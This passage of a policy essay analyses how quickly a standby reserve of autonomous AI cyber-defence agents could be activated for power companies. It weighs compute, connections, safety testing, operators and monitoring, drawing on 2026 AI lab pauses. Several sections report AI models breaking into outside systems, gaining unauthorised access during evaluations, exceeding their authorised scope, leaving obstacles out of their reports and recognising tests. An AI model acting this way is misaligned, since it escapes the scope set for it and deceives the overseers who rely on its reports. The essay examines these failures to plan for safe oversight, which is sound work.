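| Computing power | Minutes if a supplier has some to spare, a year or more if somebody has to build it | Lapsed contracts, models that need more of it |
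| Safety evidence | Weeks to months | A new version of the model, better tests |
| Operators | Months | Departures, lack of practice |

Some of this work has to wait for other work. Suppose the company gets access to a model in two weeks and then spends eight weeks on the tools, while a separate team spends 12 weeks setting up the connections. Testing the whole system takes another four weeks, during which the operators practise, so the agent is ready after 16 weeks. Getting the model a week sooner would not shorten this, because testing would still have to wait for the connections. Even if only the tests remained, four weeks would be far too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend.

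### The model and its tools

Few defenders could train a model of their own. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at its release in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A power company would therefore rent a model from one of a few suppliers or run a freely available one on its own machines.

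The best model does not stay the best for long, but a surpassed model can still be useful to a defender. That depends on whether the attacker has a better one.

Model capability can change a lot within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In an internal OpenAI test that used recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser, the newer model ran its own code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for the older one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

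The newer model, GPT-6.2, has drawbacks for defenders. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests and acknowledges that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security work that it permits. A company that updated its reserve automatically could have weakened its defence, but never updating could have left it facing a stronger attacker.

Adapting a general model is like making the pathogen-specific part of a vaccine on a platform. Model suppliers do some of this work. According to the website Claw Times, OpenAI has offered defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of a general model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. A less permissive tier gave verified defenders the ordinary model with more precise safeguards.

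The rest of the adaptation is local, because the agent has to know which server runs the control room and which machines must not restart on a cold evening. A written description of the network stays useful when the company changes models, as long as somebody updates it, but software tuned to one model may need more work with each change.

### Connections and permissions

An agent that can only read a network's records needs accounts on the machines, a network route to them and written authority to use both before it can change anything.

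A power company has good reasons to be slow to give an AI agent access to its systems. It usually keeps the systems that operate the grid apart from its office network, and any new connection between them could help an intruder as well as the agent. Engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance before changing a control system. Mandatory standards also require American grid operators to authorise and document configuration changes to many important systems.

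Then the company has to decide what the agent may do by itself. Wrongly cutting off an office laptop does little harm, but cutting off a control server could cause the blackout the company is trying to prevent. Someone also needs the authority to switch the agent on at any hour. Uganda's ethics and regulatory bodies cleared the 2025 vaccine trial in a day because they had already studied the plan, and a utility's lawyers and grid engineers would also need to review the plan for the agent in advance.

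The agent's connections can break without anyone noticing. If it has 40 of them, and each has a 1 per cent chance every month of breaking because a password expires or someone replaces a machine, four or five would probably have stopped working after a year without a check. The company would find out during the attack whether it needed the broken ones.

### Computing power

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Models process text in short pieces called *tokens*. OpenAI charges $8 for every million tokens GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 for every million it writes. An agent that read 50 million tokens and wrote 2 million each day would cost $480 a day, and 100 such agents would cost $48,000 a day.

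Monitoring the agents adds to the cost. After a security incident in July, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring to many more of its research runs, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. With monitoring at that rate, the 100 agents would cost about $57,600 a day, which is small compared with the cost of a regional blackout.

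Availability is the harder problem, because an attacker may hit many companies at once. If a supplier has room for 500 more agents and 40 power companies each ask for 100, an equal split gives each about 12. Missile programmes that share a nozzle maker also compete for limited capacity. New capacity would come too late. In 2024 xAI said it had built its first large data centre in 122 days, which was exceptionally fast and relied on an existing factory building.

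The company might also lose its internet connection, or cut it to shut the intruder out, and then it could not reach a model in a distant data centre. It could still use a smaller model on its own servers, but that model would perform worse.

### Evidence that it behaves safely

The company needs test results showing that the agent stays within its authorised scope, reports honestly on its work and stops when told. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

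A customer can't assume that the next version of a model will be at least as good. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not do as well as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae reports that the released GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often when describing their work, and that in early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. OpenAI then adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions.

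Vaccine developers can carry some safety evidence from one product on a platform to the next. A defender can reuse its tests on a new model, but relying on the old model's results would be unwise. If a new version appears every 75 days and testing takes four weeks, then for more than a third of the time the defender has to choose between an older model it has tested and a newer one it hasn't.

The tests go out of date too. OpenAI (2026) updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, on 22 September, 19 days after the release began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe, and it has since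 added tests for it.

Even if an agent stays within its scope in all 300 tests, the usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that it leaves its scope less than about 1 per cent of the time. In an emergency with 5,000 tasks, it could still do so up to about 50 times. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

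### Trained operators

Operators watch what the agent does, check its reports and stop it if it goes wrong. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least four people and in practice about five. A utility could cover a weekend with fewer by running long shifts, but not an emergency that lasts a month.

Under OpenAI's rules for its own research, for example, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they should pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore run for an hour after the monitoring detected the problem, which is a long time on a network that controls a power grid.

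Anthropic uses a faster method in its security evaluations. An automatic classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm in an evaluation wastes one test run, but on the power company's network it would switch off the defence during an attack, so the company would have to decide in advance how many false alarms it could accept.

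People also misjudge alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use too long. Operators who work with an agent only once a year would probably do worse.

Staff could learn the basics in weeks, but recruiting people who already understand both the grid and AI agents could take months. They then forget some of their training, and what they learned about one model may mislead them about the next. The Ugandan investigators showed that a refresher can be short if the first training was thorough. Their staff needed only a day, but they were returning to the same vaccine and almost the same protocol.

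### Where vaccines and munitions are a poor guide

A supplier with enough computing power can start 1,000 copies of a model almost at once, so the first-unit and full-supply deadlines could be much closer together than they are for vaccines or missiles. The remaining gap comes from installation, which takes time because every defender's network is different. If a team needed three weeks to connect the agent at one power company, 20 teams would need 45 weeks to reach 300 companies.

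Nobody can store finished defence the way an army stores missiles. The closest equivalent to a bridging stock is the existing security team and its bounded tools, which must hold out until the agent starts. But computing power costs less to keep in reserve than an idle factory because it can do other work in the meantime, provided the owner will interrupt that work when the agent is needed.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. An army that finds a bad batch of shells can withdraw that batch and fire the rest. But if a flaw in a model leads an agent to damage one company's network, every other company running that model has the same flaw in its copy, and all of them may have to stop using it at once.

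A supplier can also cut off access. In September, OpenAI paused both the training and its own use of its most capable models. The pause did not cut off customers, but a more serious incident might have. A company that depends on one supplier could lose access to its reserve because of an accident elsewhere.

### What the 2026 pauses show about restarting

No company has yet activated a standby AI capability of this kind, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted parts of their work during 2026. Most of the stoppages involved *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

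| What stopped | For how long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training tasks, April | About a month | A rebuilt review process and a new check of every repaired task |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training tasks, summer | Several weeks, with some still stopped on 31 August | A new classifier and reviews by hand |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release, August | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attack tests and wider monitoring |
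| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Smaller trial runs and new requirements for training environments |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Repairs, tighter network limits, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | A new version, nearly two months later |

The companies already had the models, chips and staff, and spent the time checking and repairing. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately. On 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety research would go first. The largest run restarted ten days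 later, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

By the spring, Anthropic was already creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on each task that the automatic system flagged. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Human review is the slowest stage in such a process. A power company with only two engineers to recheck 40 connections would have the same problem.

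The security work also took a lot of labour. From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. A power company could not easily copy this small mobilization.

OpenAI's September restart was the quickest of these. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained internet access that it should not have had, and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and they found several that it had to fix. The August work on isolation and monitoring probably helped, much as the 2022 preparations helped Uganda in 2025. But the incident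 may also have been easier to contain, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to finish early.

It is hard to tell whether 11 days was long enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

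Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued during the August pause that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The start time of a standby capability then depends on the standard. If the power company hasn't chosen a standard before the attack, it will choose one during the attack, when a low standard looks most attractive.

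These cases don't give a start time for the power company. Training may need stricter checks than running a finished model, because a model's behaviour can change as it trains. But the power company's checks could take longer, because it would have far fewer specialists and would be working on systems where mistakes cause blackouts.

### Capabilities that companies partly held back

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the Critical level can, with suitable tools, discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks largely on its own.

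Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations in an access programme called Daybreak. Ordinary customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful cyber functions, with wider access for defenders planned later.

Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way. Its generally available models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without those safeguards so that they can do defensive work.

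In both cases the capability exists, but most people can't use it, mainly because the companies want to prevent misuse. Selected partners can use it every day, which makes it more like a warm line than a reserve. These partners find faults and gain experience, and the companies can admit more of them without making anything new.

Giving a customer access may take minutes, but preparing the customer to use the model safely takes longer. On 31 August, Anthropic was still writing its safety practices for Mythos 5 partners, who already had the model. It had recently asked outside evaluators to check their isolated test systems before every run and to state in each prompt what the model may and may not touch. A power company that received access during an attack would have to learn all of this while responding to it.

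A power company outside the group would also have to rely on the ordinary product, whose safeguards could get in the way. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a test of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says the extra checks might pause or stop some long tasks. The checks are a sensible precaution against attackers, but they could also interrupt an agent removing an intruder from a network, because that is a long task that looks suspicious.

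### Would governments be ready?

A large attack on the grid would involve the government as well as the power company. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries out a method for judging which government capabilities would be usable in an AI crisis. It lists 65 capabilities, each described as an action on a target, such as containing a deployed model. It also includes 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI.

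For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters asked whether the capability would help, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could field it in the time the scenario allowed without specific preparation. They judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities could not be fielded in time without that preparation.

This is weak evidence. The research team did the rating itself, scored each of the 13 capabilities at most twice, and left the other 52 unrated. Mengesha and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they don't hold them strongly. The ratings are informed guesses, since no government has yet used most of these capabilities. They also assume an average competent government, so a real one could be much better or worse prepared.

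Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still be unable to respond. In the biological and cyber scenarios, by contrast, the raters thought existing institutions could field several capabilities without special preparation. That is plausible for an attack on a power grid, because governments and utilities have dealt with network intruders for decades.

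The raters tended to judge capabilities less available when they depended closely on new private infrastructure such as AI models and the computing systems behind them. A standby agent depends on both, so this finding is less reassuring about the reserve itself. Coordination between institutions was useful in the most scenarios but seldom changed the outcome on its own. Containing a deployed AI system was needed less often but was most likely to be decisive. For the power company, containment means being able to stop its own agent.

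## Choosing the investments that would make a standby AI capability fast

A defender that knows the six parts its reserve needs still has to decide which to prepare first. Most published proposals concern computing power, and a defender that followed them could spend a lot of money without starting any sooner.

### Which tasks set the start date

Every duration in the following example is invented. A government agency wants to be able to put autonomous AI agents on the networks of ten power companies during a large cyberattack. It has prepared nothing, and its staff expect the work to take this long:

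- Adapting a model to the companies' networks takes 30 days.
- Safety testing takes another 45 days and has to wait for the adapted model.
- Installing connections and permissions takes 60 days and can go on in parallel.
- Obtaining computing power takes 40 days, also in parallel.
- A joint drill with the companies takes 10 days, once everything else is ready.

The number of days until the agents start is

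$$T = \max(30 + 45,\ 60,\ 40) + 10 = 85$$

The critical path consists of adaptation, testing and the drill. The tests use copies of the companies' networks. If they had to wait for the real connections, the agents wouldn't start until day 115.

Suppose the agency first signs a contract that cuts the wait for computing power from 40 days to one. The agents still start on day 85, because the chips sit idle until the testers finish.

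The agency should begin by adapting and testing the model before an emergency. Some work will remain when the emergency comes, because networks change and the supplier may just have released a new version. If two days of adaptation and ten days of testing remain, installation becomes the longest task and the agents start on day 70. The table shows the effect of preparing the other tasks too.

| Task prepared in advance, in this order | Days left in the task | Days until the agents start | Days until the start if only this task is unprepared |
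|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85 | |
| Adapting and testing the model | 2 + 10 | 70 | 76 |
| Installation | 3 | 50 | 61 |
| Computing power | 1 | 22 | 41 |
| Joint drill | 1 | 13 | 22 |

For an agency that means to prepare everything eventually, the last column is a better guide than the savings going down the table. Leaving the model unprepared would add 63 days, while leaving out computing power would add 28. Computing power saves the most going down the table, also 28 days, but only because the agency has already prepared the model and the connections. The drill saves nine days whenever the agency prepares it, since nothing else happens at the same time.

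The order of investments depends on the estimates of how long each task takes. If installation took 90 days, testing in advance would save no time at first, and the agency should begin with the connections. If nobody had spare chips and a data centre had to be built, which took a year, the agents would start on day 375, and computing power would be the only investment worth making at first. The agency should therefore time each task once before it spends much on any of them.

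### Retesting each new model

To keep the model ready, the agency needs a permanent team that adapts the agent to each new version, reruns the tests and keeps its descriptions of the ten networks up to date. Nobody seems to have published what this costs. Eight people at $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year. Testing five versions a year on 300 tasks each would add about $700,000, if each task used a day of a busy agent's time at $480.

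One team might not keep up with new releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and in the example, adapting and testing a model from scratch also takes 75 days. At that pace, a team that started over with every version would finish each one on the day the next appeared, so it has to reuse most of its tools and tests or skip some versions.

The last version the agency approved is worth keeping because it would need no further adaptation or testing. The agents could start with it in four days, three to restore the connections and one for a short drill, while the team tested the newer version. But the older model might not be good enough against the attacker. The supplier might also have withdrawn it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the approved version available.

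The managers of the PAC-3 MSE interceptor set a precedent for this work when they scheduled redesigns before parts went out of production.

### Connecting the networks and signing the agreements

The agency can install and test each connection, then switch it off. Two named people at each power company would have the authority to switch it on. Three days would remain for restoring accounts and repairing whatever had broken. If each of the ten companies needs one engineer for this work, together they would spend $2.5 million a year.

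The security risk may matter more than the salaries. An intruder would gain a lot from a dormant account that can disconnect machines, so a cautious company might leave a cable unplugged and accept a slightly slower start.

Missing agreements can also limit an emergency effort that has the machines it needs. In March 2020, American agencies, universities and companies pooled their supercomputers for COVID-19 research. Their consortium had a working procedure within a week, partly because the National Science Foundation already had a system for reviewing proposals. But the members had no formal partnership agreements, so they could support only open, publishable work. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House blueprint for a permanent reserve, warns that this restriction is too narrow for cybersecurity or for protecting critical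 infrastructure.

Three years later, the legal authorities for the planned reserve were still unsettled. In August 2024, 20 experts worked through how the reserve would respond to a gas leak in the Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. They found that a lack of proper legal authorities would obstruct cooperation between agencies, according to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025). IDA, a research organisation whose institute ran the exercise, advised settling those authorities before a crisis.

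Congress has tried to speed up the approval of cloud software for Pentagon networks. The 2026 defence authorisation act sets mandatory timelines for the officials who make those decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A power company could set similar deadlines for its own lawyers and grid engineers, though deadlines won't help if those teams are too short-staffed to meet them.

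Somebody also has to decide to start, and the 13 days begin only then. If the decision takes a week, the agents start on day 20. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, US airlines promise aircraft to the military in return for peacetime business, and the rules settle in advance who can call the aircraft up. The head of US Transportation Command can do so with the defence secretary's approval, in one of three stages according to the size of the crisis (U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*).

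An AI reserve could have stages too. Agents that only search records could start early, agents that disconnect office computers would need a further decision, and agents that touch the control systems would need another. On the civilian side, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, which would cost relatively little.

The agency can also gain time by acting on a warning. Loidolt wants the Pentagon to choose *tripwires*, which are statements or actions by an adversary that would trigger a surge. If the agency responded to a tripwire by starting the testing and reserving the chips 13 days before an attack, the agents would be ready when the attack came. False alarms would waste some staff time and computing power, but the agents would not yet have access to a real network.

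### Reserving computing power

An agency that wanted computing power at a day's notice could rent it all year and leave it idle. Running 100 agents at one power company, with monitoring, costs about $57,600 a day at list prices, so renting enough computing power for ten companies would cost about $210 million a year.

Buying the right to interrupt somebody else's work would be cheaper. If a supplier accepted 5 per cent of the full price as a yearly fee, the agency would pay about $10.5 million a year, plus about $17 million in usage for a 30-day emergency. The 5 per cent is a guess, and a supplier with a queue of customers would probably ask for more.

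Under the Council's blueprint, federal agencies would instead buy about 20 per cent more capacity than they normally need and use the extra for their ordinary work. In return, they would have to give up a much larger share of their systems in an emergency. An agency that spends $50 million a year on computing would pay another $10 million for its extra capacity. The reserve would also need an office and a shared software platform, each costing about $2 million a year.

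An emergency response disrupts ordinary users' work. The 2020 consortium delayed other research by taking over the machines that research used. A standby plan should therefore interrupt work that can wait, such as long research calculations, and the owners of that work should agree to this beforehand.

#### The airline model

Most of these proposals borrow from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. In 2014, the Air Force required an airline to pledge at least 30 per cent of its suitable passenger aircraft, with four complete crews for each. Once it received a mission, the airline had 24 to 48 hours to have an aircraft ready. Inspectors visited before the first contract, and the Pentagon reviewed each airline every six months.

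The arrangement has worked at two different scales. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the airlines flew 5,460 missions and carried 726,000 passengers (Air Force Historical Foundation, *August 17, 1990*). For the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, and commercial airliners made more than 420 flights (Federal Times, *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites*, 2023).

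The government prefers not to use its power to call up aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Transportation Command asked the airlines for volunteers at a classified briefing. Five companies volunteered, and five or six freighters a day flew supplies to Poland, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). Needless call-ups would hurt the airlines' business and might drive them out of the programme. An agency that reserves computing power has the same reason to interrupt its suppliers rarely.

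The peacetime business offered in return for standby capacity has to be worth having. In *Military Readiness* (December 2002), the GAO found that airlines had pledged more aircraft than the Pentagon's war plans needed, but warned that the incentives might be losing their effect. Some airlines couldn't bid for the peacetime work that was supposed to reward them. Data centre owners may need even more persuading, since they already have plenty of customers. The largest cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories, which leaves smaller users struggling to find capacity, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.

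Other parts of the government have copied the airline model. In March 2025 the Space Force awarded its first contracts for commercial satellite services that can expand in a crisis (C4ISRNET's *House proposes manufacturing network to boost wartime arms production*, 2025). In June 2026 House lawmakers proposed a "civil reserve industrial base" of commercial companies (Defense One's *Defense Business Brief*, 2026).

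#### Proposals for reserving chips

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a US think tank, proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve of this kind. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance and certify them in peacetime, so they could switch to classified work in a war. The think tank reports that in the first 38 days of the US campaign against Iran, daily use of the military's Maven targeting system rose to about 45 times its starting level, peaking at 20 billion tokens a day.

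The 1,000 agents at the ten power companies would process about 52 billion tokens a day, more than twice Maven's peak. The hypothetical agency would need a lot of computing power at short notice, and a contract that worked for ten companies might not work for 100.

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, Carroll (2026), a Space Force major, also opposes stockpiling chips in government buildings. She argues that the chips would sit idle between crises and that the military would compete with commercial buyers for scarce supplies. She suggests that the military could instead run classified work in commercial data centres, with software controls to keep it separate. She thinks this could cut the time needed to retrain an important model from weeks to days. She accepts that the controls are not foolproof and that foreign nationals may work in those buildings.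 A power company would face a milder version of this security problem, since the records its agents read would show an enemy where its network is weak.

The Pentagon is seeking its own computing capacity as well as commercial capacity. Its 2027 budget request includes new hardened data centres with their own chips, according to DefenseScoop. The Special Competitive Studies Project puts the whole request for AI infrastructure at nearly $30 billion. Owned capacity is harder for a supplier to withdraw, but its chips go out of date whether or not an emergency comes.

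The emergency may also destroy the reserve. In March 2026 drones hit three of the data centres run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to DefenseScoop's *data centers*. The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise had raised this problem when the White House asked for advice on its blueprint. It also suggested barring suppliers from opting out once the reserve needed what they had promised. The agency should reserve capacity in at least two places far apart and keep the smaller models that can run on the companies' own servers.

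In some cases, computing power is the slowest part. Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when the model became available because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was already in place. The laboratory had its own researchers and wanted the model for research, so it didn't have to connect an agent to ten other organisations' networks. If the invented agency installed its computing power in advance, as Los Alamos did, it would still have to wait for its tests.

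### Timed drills

A joint drill tests whether the people and systems work together. The agency's operators start the agents on each company's network, where the agents first only read records and then take a few harmless actions while the company's engineers practise stopping them. If 40 people take part for ten days at $1,000 a day each, a drill costs $400,000, and two a year cost less than either the model team or the connections.

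In an emergency, the agency might then need only a day's refresher, as the Ugandan teams did in 2025. This assumes that most of the people on duty took part in the last drill.

The blueprint recommends at least one exercise a year. The Council wants the exercises to test software and build working relationships between computing staff and the specialists who would use the machines, such as epidemiologists. The Space Force goes further with its satellite reserve. Member companies receive threat intelligence and will take part in training and wargames, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*.

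Timing each task in a drill also corrects the estimates in the table. If restoring the connections turned out to take 20 days instead of three, installation would be the longest task again. The agency would start on day 21 and could stop paying to make testing faster.

### Holding out until the agents start

Thirteen days is a long time in a cyberattack, and the companies' security teams have to defend their systems with bounded tools until the agents start. Suppliers already offer good bounded tools to defenders they have vetted.

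The bridging-stock formula can be used to estimate how much extra help the teams need, though here the shortfall adds to a backlog instead of drawing down a stock. Suppose each company receives 300 alerts a day during the attack and its team can investigate 200. The backlog would reach 1,300 alerts after 13 days and 8,500 after 85. If one extra investigator with bounded tools can clear 20 alerts a day, five would cover the shortfall. At $2,000 a day each, they would cost $130,000 per company for 13 days and $850,000 for 85.

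The harm from the backlog can grow faster than the backlog itself. An alert that nobody has investigated may point to an intruder who is still moving to other machines, so a delay in the first days is worse than the same delay later, as in an epidemic.

If 50 extra investigators are enough for all ten companies, the agency doesn't need autonomous agents. The case for a reserve depends on an attack so large that no one could find enough investigators to handle it. At 3,000 alerts a day per company, the ten companies would need 1,400 more investigators. Before building a reserve, the agency should count how many investigators it could borrow.

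### Does readiness require use?

An opponent of the reserve can accept every number in the table and still doubt that the agents would start on day 13. The missile lines that surged after 2022 were already running, while the Stinger line took years to restart. By the same reasoning, an AI reserve will be fast only if autonomous agents are already running, so a defender that wants to avoid running them can't have a fast reserve.

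The airline model supports the opponent's argument. In 2024 the airlines in the reserve carried more than 90 per cent of the US military's passengers and 40 per cent of its cargo in day-to-day operations. An airline had to provide comparable commercial service for a year before it could offer to fly for the Pentagon, so a company that kept aircraft only for emergencies could not have joined.

Autonomous agents are also becoming common elsewhere. More than half of US government agencies are adopting them, and some already identify cyber intrusions, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). This weakens the objection a little, because the supplier's staff and systems will stay in practice even if one power company's do not. But the Stinger line also had other customers, and their orders did not keep enough workers and parts ready for when the US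 Army ordered again.

Uganda's 2025 trial is the best evidence that a response capacity can stay ready without regular use. The team started in four days, although nobody had given a dose under that protocol in the two years before the outbreak. But a missile line loses suppliers and an AI reserve loses its model, so both go out of date in ways that a frozen vial does not. Whether an unused reserve stays ready therefore depends on how quickly its parts change and whether anyone keeps them up to date, and AI models change faster than missile parts.

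A defender has two ways to practise without putting agents on its real network. It can use bounded products that run on the same models, computing power and staff as the reserve. It can also run agents at a low rate in a test copy of the network that has no link to the real one.

| Part of the reserve | Bounded products in daily use | Agents in an isolated test network |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same model, used every day | Same model, used every week |
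| Adaptation and tools | Tools for reading records, none for issuing commands | All the tools, on a copy |
| Connections and permissions | Permission to read only | No contact with the real network |
| Computing power | A small, steady amount | A small amount, or a full load for a short trial |
| Safety evidence | Very little about long series of actions | Plenty, if the agent behaves the same way outside |
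| Operators | Know the model's usual mistakes but have never had to stop it | Have stopped it, but never with real customers affected |

Daily use of bounded products adds little cost, because the company wants the products anyway. In the example, suppose this use cuts adaptation from 30 days to 10, installation from 60 to 30 and the wait for computing power from 40 to 10. Testing still takes 45 days, because a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it does when it acts alone. The agents would start on day 65 instead of 85. Staff used to checking a model's advice one answer at a time would also have to learn to watch hundreds of an agent's actions and notice the one that is wrong.

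On the test network, unlike in daily use of bounded products, an agent can hunt a practice intruder, replace passwords and cut machines off, and an operator can stop it halfway. At 25 tasks a week and $480 a task, the computing costs about $620,000 a year. A version that lasts 75 days completes about 270 tasks. If it never leaves its scope during them, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that it leaves its scope on less than about 1.1 per cent of tasks. Running 25 tasks a week would probably also keep the operators in practice, but nobody has measured the minimum such a team needs.

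The copy will never match the real network exactly. When somebody replaces a server or changes a password rule, the agent is left practising on an outdated network. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would outside the test. Isolation can also fail. Claude models gained access to real computer systems during Anthropic's security evaluations, so a defender that keeps agents running in isolation still accepts some of the risk it wanted to avoid.

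The two methods work best together, because each covers most of what the other misses. Neither lets the agents change anything on the real network, and letting them do so is the step most likely to cause a blackout. The only way to practise that step is to do it, perhaps for one day twice a year on a small part of the office network, with engineers ready to restore it. The agents would then be live for two days a year, though each of those days might be riskier than a day of routine operation because the staff would have less practice.

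A defender that expects weekend-long attacks should take the objection more seriously than one that expects a month-long campaign. In the example, even an older, approved model takes four days to start, so the first defender would probably do better to run agents all the time in one limited place, such as its office laptops, and accept the risk there. The second defender could take 13 days to start and still have agents working for more than half of the campaign.

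### Signs that a claimed reserve isn't real

An official judging another agency's reserve can start by asking when it was last started without notice, how many hours that took and which version of the model ran. The agency should be able to answer. If the contract would supply a different version from the one tested, the safety evidence is out of date. In the invented example, an agency with computing power, connections and practised staff but an untested model is still 76 days away from a working capability.

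A reserve can also consist mostly of documents. NITRD lists two activities for the US computing reserve's pilot office, an exercise report from December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025, and it lists no machines. The 2024 exercise found that the reserve's focus and scope were still undecided. The office calls itself a pilot, so nobody should count it as capacity yet. An agency that describes its reserve only in terms of money, chips or signatures may be no further along. The agency should be able to state how many networks its AI agents could defend by a given day.

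The same chips or people may appear in several plans. A supplier could promise 500 agents to each of 40 companies, and every company's paperwork would look correct. When the GAO reviewed the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in 2002, it considered whether airlines would have enough crews if the military called up their National Guard and Reserve pilots to fly its own aircraft. It concluded that the airlines could supply enough crews. An AI reserve needs the same check, because a power company and the government may both be counting on the company's best operators.

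Even a well-run reserve may promise capacity that nobody has tested. In 2003 the largest stage of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet covered 927 aircraft, all due within 48 hours, but nobody had ever invoked it (Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003)). The only call-up since then took 18 aircraft. A planner should rely only on the quantities that a past call-up or drill has delivered.

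The contract may allow the supplier to decline, or require only reasonable efforts, as AstraZeneca's did. All the reserved chips may be in one region that the attacker could also reach. Or the plan may have no rule for switching the agents off afterwards. The White House blueprint calls for deactivation criteria and for managing the return to normal operations. Without such a rule, agents started in an emergency might keep running, leaving the defender with the permanent deployment it had decided against.
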